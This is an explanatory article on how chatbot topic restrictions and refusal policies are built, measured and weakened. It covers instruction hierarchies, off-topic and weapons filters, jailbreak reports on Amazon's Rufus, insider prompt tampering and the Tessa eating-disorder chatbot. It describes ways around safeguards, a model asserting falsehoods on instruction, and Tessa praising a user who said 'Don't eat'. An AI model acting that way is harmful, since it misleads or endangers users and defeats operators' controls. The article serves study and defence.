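# Robustness of topic restrictions and refusal policies in deployed chatbots

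## How chatbot restrictions are built and who can change them

A deployed chatbot is a product built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies limit what these products will do. A bank's chatbot keeps to banking, and a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude declines to help with weapons. Part of each limit comes from the model's training. The rest comes from instructions, software and settings around the model, which companies keep changing after release. A limit that worked at launch can therefore fail later, even if no user has tried to get around it.

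Up to three companies are involved in building and running a chatbot. The developer trains the model, the supplier provides the chatbot software, and the operator offers the finished chatbot to its users. OpenAI fills all three roles for ChatGPT, while a small shop is usually only an operator.

### Topic restrictions and refusal policies

A topic restriction keeps a chatbot to a stated subject or task. Suppose a garden tool shop puts an assistant on its website, and a visitor asks it for a Python program that sorts a list of names. The request is harmless and the model could easily fulfil it, but the shop doesn't want to pay for visitors' programming help. The assistant should therefore reply that it deals with tools and orders.

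A refusal policy sets out which requests a chatbot must decline, or answer only in part, because of possible harm. For example, a general chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb, whichever company runs it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public rulebook for its models, uses this example to illustrate hard rules, which neither users nor businesses building on the model can override. Most other behaviour in the rulebook is a default that users and businesses can change.

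The shop's rule exists only in whatever the operator has added, because developers train their models to write code on request. If that addition disappears, the assistant will write the Python program. The bomb refusal would mostly survive because the developer trained it into the model. However, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests less well through the company's programming interface with no safety instructions than on claude.ai, where written safety instructions precede each conversation.

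A missing topic rule can embarrass a company. In *AISPA*, an audit of the standing instructions in 88 commercial AI products, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite a car dealership's chatbot that agreed to sell a $76,000 vehicle for $1. They blame missing behavioural constraints but say other causes may have contributed.

### The path of one message

The visitor's request for a Python program passes through several layers before the chatbot replies. The order below is typical, though it varies by product, and some products leave out the filters.

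Application code, which is ordinary software that enforces fixed rules, receives the message first. If the code gives the model no way to issue refunds, for example, no conversation can produce one. The code can also reject messages that are too long or come from people who have not logged in. It cannot identify a message's topic, so the Python request goes through.

The code then places the system prompt in front of the message. A system prompt is a set of instructions from the company that is the same for every conversation and that users normally do not see. The shop's prompt might tell the assistant to discuss only garden tools, deliveries and returns. The prompt is only text and cannot block anything, so its effect depends on how reliably the model has learned to follow it.

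An input filter is a separate program or model that checks the message. Some filters apply a fixed rule, such as a list of banned words. Many are trained models that score a message for content such as violence, and a fixed rule in the code blocks the message if the score passes a threshold. The threshold is part of the configuration, the stored settings that alter behaviour without new code or training. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lets more messages through without changing the model. If the shop's filter checks only for harmful content, it is not designed to block the Python request. Filters also block some acceptable messages and miss some they should block.

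Filters can do more than block messages. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for that model, lists reminders that the company may add to a conversation when a filter fires. It also describes how some queries to the more capable Claude Fable 5 go to Opus 5 instead. Anthropic reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including some harmless ones.

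The trained model then writes a reply, and any restriction it applies is a learned tendency. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not fully match the rulebook. Training may not yet reflect the latest version, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also have produced the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

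Finally, an output filter can check the reply before the application code sends it on. It works like the input filter but can judge the actual answer. Unless someone has built a filter for off-topic content, whether the shop's visitor gets an off-topic answer depends entirely on the system prompt and how well the model follows it. OpenAI's rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), acknowledges that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk, and the company recommends several overlapping defences.

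### Why system instructions outrank user messages

A language model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one long text. Without further training, it won't reliably follow a shop's instruction to discuss only garden tools when a visitor asks about Python. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, sets out the company's ranking of messages: system, then developer, then user, then tool. System messages are instructions from the model's provider, developer messages are instructions from the business building on the model, and tool messages include material such as search results. The shop's system prompt would count as a developer message here, since the shop is using another company's model.

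They state the rule exactly. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible replies, and let $C_i$ be the replies acceptable under the instructions of the $i$-th source, starting with the highest. Then

$$B_i = B_{i-1} \cap C_i$$

if at least one reply lies in both sets, and $B_i = B_{i-1}$ if none does. In the shop, the higher instruction leaves only replies about garden tools. If a visitor asks for an answer in French, some replies satisfy both instructions, and the assistant should discuss rakes in French. No reply that keeps to garden tools contains the sorting program, so the request for it drops out.

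Guo and colleagues used trial and reward to train GPT-5-Mini to follow the rule, rather than having it calculate these sets when it answers. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages that conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, short programs checked whether each reply still obeyed that instruction, and the training rewarded replies that did. Some exercises contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, because a model can otherwise score well by refusing everything. Across 16 tests, average robustness, the share of replies that kept to the higher-ranked instruction, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attempts as they went, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. In one test of conflicts between system and developer instructions it stayed at 86%, so training the model to resist users who try to override instructions did not automatically make it better at resisting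 a business that does so.

Other models vary widely. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations five times each. On average, they followed system instructions over conflicting user requests 84.6% of the time. Overall scores, which also count conflicts with instructions hidden in tool results, ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The tests cover rules about format, accuracy and tools as well as rules that allow or forbid topics, so 84.6% is not a success rate for topic restrictions alone. In the strictest version, a model had to refuse in prescribed words to pass, so some failures there may be due only to wording.

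Products also have more parties than the usual ranking covers. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a rank for the user's stored configuration, which makes five levels and ten pairs that a model must order correctly. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn fewer than five ranks because developers fix the role labels during training, and nobody yet knows how well models handle many more.

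The ranking protects the system prompt from users by making the model defer to whoever writes that prompt, so it doesn't stop a company from changing its own restrictions. If a shop restricts its chatbot to garden tools, a model that ignores a visitor's attempt to lift the rule will still comply when someone at the shop deletes it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 complied more often than the company's other recent models with system prompts asking it to assert things it knew to be false. Hard rules set in training limit this deference, but they cover serious harm and don't affect a shop's choice of subject.

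### What system prompts contain

Lin and colleagues found that the average system prompt grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 in 2025. AI World's *System prompts and what they tell us about the chat* (2026) put the prompt of Claude Fable 5 at around 25,000 words, of which some 2,500 concern safety restrictions and users' wellbeing. It found roughly 300 words of safety text for GPT-5.6, which cover what the shopping feature may sell. The Greek news report *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* (in.gr, May 2026), which drew on the Washington Post, gave a range of 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot.

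The longest reported prompts are ones that outsiders persuaded chatbots to reveal, and AI World urges caution about such texts. Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 5 is only a few thousand words long. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) offers a likely explanation for much of the difference. Simon Willison, a programmer who archives these prompts, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a feature missing from its published text. The model replied that the product adds instructions for memory, web search and other tools, depending on which features are on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one described rules for ending a conversation, which the published prompt did not contain.

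Refusal rules take up a good part of the published Opus 5 text. It forbids sexual content involving minors, technical details that would help someone make weapons, and malicious code even for educational purposes. It also includes instructions on tone, politics, medical questions and the company's products. Topic restrictions can be odder. Willison recorded a line in the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, that bans talk of goblins, pigeons and various other creatures unless the user's query clearly calls for it.

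Only about 60% of the products that Lin and colleagues audited had any protective instruction on unsafe requests, and 38.6% contained at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. Some prompts let users replace the chatbot's default behaviour at will. The audit used prompts from public collections of leaked and disclosed texts, which may not resemble the market as a whole. A chatbot with no instructions on unsafe requests may still refuse them through training alone, but its operator is then relying entirely on layers that somebody else controls.

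### Why one edit reaches every new conversation

Training stores what a model has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Changing them takes computing time and a new round of testing. A system prompt is separate from the weights. The application code fetches the current text and places it before each conversation, so an edit takes effect in the next conversation after it is saved, without changing the model.

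According to in.gr, OpenAI apparently added the Codex line about goblins after users noticed that ChatGPT had developed a strange fixation on them. Adding a sentence was far quicker than retraining the model. Anthropic's page for Opus 5 lists versions dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026, all for the same model. The October version added rules on medicine for children, under which Claude gives a dose only from the product's label and never from memory. The November version added guidance on voting that lets Claude name a candidate who fits the views a user has shared, but still doesn't let it fill in the ballot.

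Mistakes can take effect just as quickly. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in Marketplace's *Small tweaks to AI prompts can have significant impacts on output* (2025) that small edits often have large and unpredictable effects, and that developers should test every one before release. Nobody can reliably trace what a single sentence affects in a 25,000-word prompt, as programmers often can with a line of code.

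The table compares the layers. The times are rough, and companies differ.

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast a change takes effect | Conversations it reaches | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | Engineers at the operator or supplier | Minutes to days, with a software release | All on the new version | Code history and release log |
| System prompt | Anyone with editing rights at the company that runs the product | Minutes | Every new conversation in that product | Internal version history, if the company keeps one; sometimes a public log |
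| Input and output filters | Whoever makes the filter, often the developer or supplier | Minutes for a word list, weeks for a retrained filter | All that pass through the filter | Version number and test results |
| Configuration | Administrators at the operator or supplier | Seconds to minutes | From one customer's to everyone's | Settings log, if somebody has switched it on |
| Trained model | The developer; an operator can choose another version | Weeks or months to train, minutes to switch | All products using that version | Version name and, usually, an evaluation report |

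Public records of system prompts are incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, reports that Anthropic publishes its prompts and has promised to log changes, and that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, releases its prompts in a public code repository. It found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Willison points out that Anthropic's log omits Claude Code and Claude Cowork. His archive checks the published pages daily and marks every altered word, so outsiders have a better record of Claude's instructions than of most other chatbots'.

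### Four sources of weakening

The same deleted sentence can have four quite different histories.

Lost restrictions are often the unforeseen result of an authorised change, such as shortening a prompt, updating the software or switching to a newer model. In July 2025, for example, a code update at xAI accidentally restored old instructions to Grok. Because such losses are unintended, a regression test, which repeats a fixed set of checks after each change, has a good chance of catching them if the checks cover the affected restriction.

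A company may also authorise a change to loosen the rules. This can be sensible, since a chatbot that refuses harmless questions is a poor product, but it can also be criminal. Lin and colleagues cite a Shanghai court that jailed two developers who had rewritten system prompts to get round their AI companion app's ethical limits and produce prohibited content for profit. A regression test would have detected that change, but the people reading the results would have been those who wanted it.

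Insider tampering is an unauthorised change by someone with legitimate access, such as an employee who edits a live system prompt without approval. Employees' edits to Grok's system prompt in February and May 2025 raise this problem. Change control helps by setting rules on who may propose, approve, release and reverse a change, and by keeping a record of each change. If a second person must approve every edit, no employee can release one alone.

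An outsider can make the same edit with an employee's stolen password or a key taken from a piece of software. The log will then show an apparently legitimate account making a change it is allowed to make. Requiring a second approval still helps, unless the thief controls both accounts or the stolen key can publish a release directly.

### What robustness means here

Robustness here means how much of a restriction remains after someone who builds, supplies, runs or breaks into the chatbot makes a change, and how soon anyone notices if part of the restriction is lost. In work on language models, the term usually means resistance to what users type.

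Suppose a garden shop's assistant refuses 98 of 100 off-topic test requests before an update and 60 of the same 100 afterwards. It has kept about 61% of its earlier refusal rate. If customers send 10,000 off-topic requests a day and the shop takes three days to notice the change, the assistant will have answered roughly $(0.98 - 0.60) \times 10{,}000 \times 3 = 11{,}400$ more of them than it would have before the update. If the shop had noticed within an hour, the figure would have been below 160. A weak restriction that is closely monitored can therefore lead to less damage than a stronger one that nobody checks.

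Adding layers makes a restriction more robust only if the layers fail independently. If a shop's prompt and output filter both forbid programming, the shop has two chances to block a programming request. But if one administrator account can edit the prompt and switch off the filter, a single stolen password is enough to disable both protections.

Customers can help operators notice only some of the faults in a chatbot's restrictions. People complain when a chatbot refuses a reasonable question, but a visitor who asks a garden shop's chatbot for a Python program and gets one has no reason to report it.

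## Topic and content filters in ordinary use

A topic restriction fails to block some messages it should and blocks others it shouldn't, even before anyone changes it. An operator who doesn't know both error rates before an update cannot tell afterwards whether the update made the restriction less accurate. For example, a chatbot that answers one in five off-topic requests after an update may have been doing so before it.

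Researchers usually report these errors as recall, the share of off-topic messages that a filter blocks, and precision, the share of blocked messages that were off-topic. Neither figure means much without the other. For example, *Safe responses matter* (2026), which compares filters for models that read both images and text, includes a filter named QGuard that rejected every harmful request in the test but also every safe one.

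### A separate filter for off-topic messages

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) wanted filters that would be ready before a chatbot opened to the public, when there are no real messages to train them on. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, describe how to build one from invented messages. They define a message as off-topic if it is "irrelevant to the domain or scope specified in the system prompt". The filter therefore reads two texts, the system prompt $S$ and the user's message $U$, and computes

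$$F(S, U) \in \{0, 1\},$$

where 1 means off-topic. It also gives a score between 0 and 1, to which the operator applies a threshold.

Because the scope comes from the system prompt, one filter can serve a bank and a garden shop without retraining. But deleting the topic rule from the prompt can disable both the chatbot's own restriction and the filter, since a filter that uses the same prompt then has no standard for what is off-topic. Chua and colleagues note that "off-topic" means little for a chatbot whose prompt lets it talk about anything.

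The researchers had GPT-4o write more than two million training pairs, each with a system prompt and a user message, half on-topic and half off-topic. They varied the subject, length and language, and added random seed words to stop the model from repeating itself. In a typical off-topic pair, the system prompt set up a chatbot for questions about healthcare policy and the user asked for a Python program.

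They then trained two small models, a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder, on a sample of the pairs. The bi-encoder converts the prompt and the message separately into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares the lists. The cross-encoder processes both as one text, which tends to be more accurate but suits shorter prompts. Either can check around 2,000 messages a minute on a single modest graphics processor.

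The table gives results on 17,201 pairs that the filters had not seen in training.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to label each message | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to refuse, no filter | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Comparison with six labelled examples | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Similarity of meaning between prompt and message | 0.97 | 0.42 |
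| Cross-encoder without the training | 0.53 | 0.93 |

A simple similarity check missed more than half of the off-topic messages. A plain instruction to GPT-4o did well, so on this test the trained filter's main advantage over a good system prompt was that it wrongly blocked fewer messages.

GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and these test pairs, which makes the test easy. The filters did almost as well on pairs written by Gemini, Claude and Llama models, with precision of at least 0.97 and recall of at least 0.90. They did worse on JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests, each of which Chua and colleagues paired with a random system prompt. The cross-encoder's precision fell to 0.76 and its recall to 0.68, while the bi-encoder stayed above 0.8 on both. Part of that drop may come from the test itself, because a harmless question about cooking is still off-topic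 for a legal chatbot, and a filter that blocks it is arguably right.

GovTech has used the off-topic filter internally since September 2024. However, the published error rates come from invented messages and public datasets, and the team warns that real use might differ considerably.

### Training the chatbot to stay on topic

The other approach is to train the restriction into the chatbot. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia, 2024) presents a training set of 1,080 invented conversations across nine fields, such as health, insurance and travel. Each conversation followed detailed instructions about its subject. A language model then wrote five distractors (user messages meant to pull the chatbot away from its task) for each conversation, and the researchers paired every distractor with a standard refusal.

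"CantTalkAboutThis" tested whether fine-tuning helps chatbots turn away distractors, which are user messages that stray from the assigned topic. It kept all the banking conversations out of training and used them as the test. Nvidia's 43-billion-parameter model turned away 23% of the distractors before the training and 99% afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo, which did not receive the training, turned away 74%.

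The researchers suspected that these distractors were too easy, so they asked two experts to write 100 more for 20 of the banking conversations. Recall fell for every model, to 53% for GPT-4 Turbo and 75% for the trained Nvidia model. A version trained on conversations from another model, Mixtral, still had a recall of 95%, but about a fifth of its refusals were of legitimate messages.

In an example from the paper, a chatbot whose only job is to book flights has just booked one to Miami. If the customer then asks for a good book, the request is plainly off-topic. A question about the best beaches near Miami is a harder distractor because it follows naturally from the booking but is still outside the chatbot's job. Two-thirds of the machine-written distractors broke the rule about the main subject, compared with a third of the human-written ones, which more often broke rules about the order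 or tone of the conversation.

The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 100 human-written distractors, all from a single field. The scoring also relied on set phrases such as "I am sorry", so a model that steered the customer back in other words could be counted as failing. The gap between machine-written and human-written distractors is too large for these two problems to explain, and it suggests that the near-perfect scores in the GovTech tests would not hold with real customers either.

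If the operator switches to another model, a separate filter stays in place but a trained restriction is lost. Engineers can also update a filter without retraining the chatbot. The advantage of a trained restriction is that an administrator can't remove it by changing a setting.

### Newer models and combined rules

By 2025, many chatbots followed a topic rule well without special training. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to turn each model into 21 specialised assistants, including one for a bank and one for medical appointments. They gave every assistant on-topic questions and 3,351 exam questions from unrelated subjects. They also rewrote the exam questions to look on-topic, which tests how well a model follows the rule when a user tries to get round it.

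The table gives a selection of their results in English.

| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
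| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The plain questions come closest to ordinary use, and most of the larger models handled them well. But if an operator had switched from Claude Opus 4.1 to the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same prompt, the restriction would have almost entirely stopped working. GPT-4o mini was too strict and refused more than a third of legitimate questions. All these models now have successors, so the table is better evidence of how much models differ than of how any current product behaves.

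A setting can affect refusal rates as much as the choice of model. Qwen-3 (32B) refused 97% of plain off-topic questions with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but 38% with it on. For Qwen-3 (30B), reasoning raised the rate from 82% to nearly 100%, so only a test could show whether reasoning would raise or lower refusals.

Lei and colleagues also tried placing a reminder of the system prompt after each user message. With the reminder, Llama-3.3 refused 98% of plain off-topic questions and accepted almost as many legitimate ones as before. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 97% to 57%.

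Single-message tests probably overstate how reliably these models refuse off-topic questions. As a personnel assistant, Llama-3.3 refused almost 100% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered a disguised one. Sreedhar and colleagues likewise found that most models became easier to distract as conversations grew longer.

Real requests can also fall under several rules at once. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 conversations from deployed chatbots and found that 48% involved more than one rule. Suppose a food company lets its chatbot describe products but forbids personal medical advice, and a customer with diabetes asks what to order for lunch. The chatbot should describe the dishes and leave out the medical advice. A filter that can only pass or block the message cannot produce that answer.

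Liu and colleagues wrote 900 such requests for 30 invented companies. Each request came with a list of what the reply had to contain and avoid, and a second model marked the replies against the list. When five chatbot models had to follow one rule at a time, they made errors in 2% to 4% of cases. When the same rules applied together, the error rate ranged from 16% for GPT-5.5 to 49% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Most models had particular difficulty with rules that require a step before an answer, such as checking who the customer is, and often gave the information before taking that step.

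These rates overstate failures in everyday traffic, because the researchers chose requests that test the boundary between rules. Two of the chatbots failed 32% of the chosen requests, compared with about 4% of those that a model simply wrote from the same companies' rules. However, the marking model missed 30% of the errors that people found, so the true rates on the hard requests are probably higher than reported. Liu and colleagues also tried 90 requests on the public chatbots of three American cities, Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the replies wrong.

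### Why a good filter can be wrong most of the time

A filter can have a low error rate and still block more legitimate messages than off-topic ones, because off-topic messages are rare. Suppose a retailer's chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day and 2% of them are off-topic. If its filter catches 95% of the off-topic messages and wrongly blocks 3% of the rest, it blocks 1,900 off-topic messages and 2,940 legitimate ones each day.

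Of the 2,000 off-topic messages, the filter stops 1,900 and misses 100. Of the 98,000 legitimate ones, it blocks 2,940. That makes 4,840 blocks in total, and only about 39% of them are correct. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of messages that are off-topic, $r$ the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ the share of legitimate messages that it blocks, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

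The same arithmetic applies to the GovTech filter. Its precision and recall were both 0.99 in a test where half the messages were off-topic, which implies that it blocks about 1% of legitimate messages. At the retailer, where a smaller share of messages is off-topic, the same filter would make 1,980 correct blocks and 980 wrong ones, a precision of 67%.

An operator who moves the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. In the table below, the middle row repeats the example above, and the other two rows also use invented rates.

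| Threshold | Off-topic messages stopped | Off-topic messages missed | Legitimate messages blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (strict) | 1,980 | 20 | 7,840 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1,900 | 100 | 2,940 | 39% |
| 0.7 (loose) | 1,600 | 400 | 490 | 77% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 spares 2,450 customers a day a wrongful refusal but lets through 300 more off-topic messages. The change is worthwhile unless a missed message harms the company more than about eight times as much as a wrongful refusal. It is probably sensible for a shop that would give away a little programming help, but it would be reckless for a filter that blocks instructions for weapons.

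Users complain only about wrongful blocks, so staff who judge a filter by complaints will conclude that it is too strict and raise its threshold. Complaints then fall, which looks like success. If this happens several times, the filter can end up blocking very little, although each change seemed reasonable to the person who made it. Some products also let customers switch a filter off.

Chua and colleagues advise operators to choose the threshold by piloting with real users, and report that GovTech's teams usually choose a value between 0.4 and 0.6. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which proposes another kind of topic filter, recommends setting the threshold on representative traffic and monitoring errors over time. It also warns that wrongful blocks may affect some groups of users or topics more than others. For example, an average wrongful-block rate of 3% could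 hide a much higher rate among customers who write in a second language.

Developers can also make wrongful blocks less annoying without changing the filter's threshold. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes an assistant for questions about university rules, whose strict filters often rejected valid questions for containing a forbidden word. The developers added a search for related material that the assistant is allowed to discuss. If the search finds any, the assistant offers the student a reworded question to click on.

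### A filter for weapons questions

Anthropic's filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons wrongly block messages far less often than the invented retailer's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which had an input filter and an output filter. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not discuss. Because the output filter did not receive the question, it could pass a reply that looked harmless by itself but answered a harmful request.

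Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced separate filters for the question and the reply with one that checks both together. This made the system harder to bypass but increased the computation it needed by half. They then reduced the computation by running a light check on every conversation and a thorough one only on suspicious conversations.

The cheap check is a probe, which uses the numbers that the chatbot's model computes anyway while it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

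$$p = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi + b),$$

where $\psi$ stands for the model's internal numbers, $W$ and $b$ for what the probe has learned, and $\sigma$ for a function that squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. For a mid-sized model, the researchers estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token, a token being a word or part of one. Running even a small separate model as a filter takes about 8 billion. In training, they averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that a single alarming word would not condemn a harmless reply.

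If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second filter, made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the conversation. The system combines the two results, before their conversion into probabilities, as

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{filter}},$$

and refuses if the total is high enough. The probe can afford to be jumpy, since a false alarm only leads to a second check.

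Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which scores conversations without affecting them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second filter, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At that rate, it would refuse 50 of every 100,000 messages, counting both correct and mistaken refusals.

The table compares the paper's four systems. In it, a serious weakness is a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

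| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One filter that reads both sides | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Small filter, then larger filter | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then probe and filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

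The clearest gain is in computing overhead. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's own summary, puts it at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the original system. Lower overhead saves money and also helps robustness, because it gives staff one less reason to remove the filter.

The reduction in wrongful refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports a fall of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, and describes both figures as refusals of harmless queries. The paper's 0.05% covers everything the system flagged, including correctly flagged messages, so the wrongful share may be smaller. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Refusals fell by about a third from that rate, and two of the intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one.

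The evidence on resistance to attack is encouraging but thin, because one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts is hard to distinguish from two in 226,000. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the final system and found no method that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find such methods for the version with two ordinary filters.

Weapons are easier to filter than ordinary topics in one respect, because very few people ask a chatbot anything close to a question about nerve agents, while a travel company's customers ask about beaches all day. The wrongful blocks that remain probably affect people who work on subjects close to the restricted ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate filters did.

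The probe's weights are also fitted to the internal activations of one model, so Anthropic needs a new probe for each new model. Releasing a new model with the old probe could weaken the filter even though the probe itself had not changed. Users would not notice, because they have to trust the company's claim that a filter ran at all.

### Rufus and the McDonald's screenshots

Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus shows how a topic restriction can fail in a widely used product. In July 2024, a user posted on social media that Rufus would answer questions unrelated to shopping. Dror and Lanyado (2024) tested the claim in *Bad Rufus*, a post for the security company Lasso, and found that ordinary questions were enough to get such answers. Rufus answered requests it should have refused, and its refusals were erratic. In one exchange it declined to help find an item of clothing but listed shops that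 sold a dangerous chemical. Lasso sells protection for chatbots and so benefits from such findings, but its researchers put their names to the test and dated it.

The problem apparently lasted until at least March 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* reported that users could still get the assistant to leave its shopping role. Fast Company wrote the following month that Reddit users blamed a simple keyword filter, but this is their guess and Amazon has not confirmed it. The same article dates the clothing and chemicals exchange to late 2025 or early 2026, though Lasso had already published it in July 2024.

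Futurism found a narrower fix. After its reporters told Amazon about one product that could endanger customers in a mental health crisis, Rufus began to decline questions about that product when they followed messages about suicide, but not questions about other risky products. An operator that retests only the reported case will think such a fix has removed the fault.

Amazon changed the name of Rufus to Alexa for Shopping on 13 May 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026), the new tool appears by default in the search bar, whereas customers had to click an icon to open Rufus. Any fault that remains from Rufus will therefore reach more people, but tests of Rufus can't show whether the new tool still has any.

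A similar claim about McDonald's, which stories like these made easy to believe, is unconfirmed. In spring 2026, people posted screenshots and videos on LinkedIn, Instagram and X that appeared to show the company's customer service assistant debugging Python code, and told readers to stop paying for Claude. According to one summary on X, the posts drew 1.6 million views. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots and videos were presumed fake. The source was anonymous, so the denial isn't conclusive.

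A nearly identical story about the restaurant chain Chipotle had spread in March. In that case, a company spokeswoman said on the record that somebody had doctored the image and that the chain's assistant didn't use generative AI and couldn't write code. Outsiders can at least test that statement by talking to the assistant.

Anyone can fake a screenshot of a chatbot in minutes, and all the McDonald's posts used the same image as proof. Failing to reproduce the reported behavior doesn't disprove it, since chatbots can answer the same question differently and the company may have changed the prompt. The operator's records of the conversation and of the prompt in use at the time would be much better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

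## Tessa, 2022–2023: a supplier's upgrade removes a limit

The strictest topic restriction lets a chatbot send only replies that people have written in advance. Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) put on its website in February 2022, began with this restriction. Later that year its supplier, Cass, added a feature that generated new answers. In May 2023 Tessa gave visitors weight-loss advice, which can be dangerous for people with eating disorders, and NEDA took it offline.

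### Why the designers wrote every reply

Researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and other universities built Tessa to deliver a prevention programme for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. An earlier online version worked better with human moderators, but they cost too much for a programme meant to reach many people. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the chatbot took over part of the moderators' role. It led each user through an introduction and eight conversations in a fixed order, on subjects such as exercise and critical comments.

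The team chose prewritten replies partly for safety, because it could control what Tessa said. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the project, said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that AI "isn't ready for this population". A chatbot that generates its own replies would also have required large databases and technical skills that most such teams lack. If Tessa proved effective, the researchers hoped to use its conversations to train a version that could generate its own replies.

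Tessa did contain some AI: an algorithm classed each message as positive, negative or unsure, and the chatbot sent the reply the team had written for that class. If a user asked something outside the script, Tessa replied that it had no good answer yet and steered the user back to the programme. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that the algorithm means Tessa was never truly rule-based, and Chan and colleagues themselves call it a hybrid. But the algorithm only chose between approved replies, so it could send one at the wrong moment but could not invent a diet plan.

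In early use, one user typed that she hated her appearance and had no friends, and Tessa told her to keep recognising her great qualities. Another user, asked for a healthy eating goal, answered "Don't eat", and Tessa praised her hard work. The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and read the transcripts every month for six months, which took at most 60 hours in total. They found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 lines of user comments.

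Chan and colleagues also learned that changing one part of the chatbot could break another. After they added a reminder for users who had not entered an ID, the command for stopping messages failed. They advised reviewing transcripts regularly, even for a finished programme. They could edit the script themselves, but the supplier owned the software, and deeper changes required its engineers.

### What the trial tested

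The researchers then tested the prewritten version in a randomised trial. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports that they assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to either the chatbot or a waiting list and followed both groups for six months.

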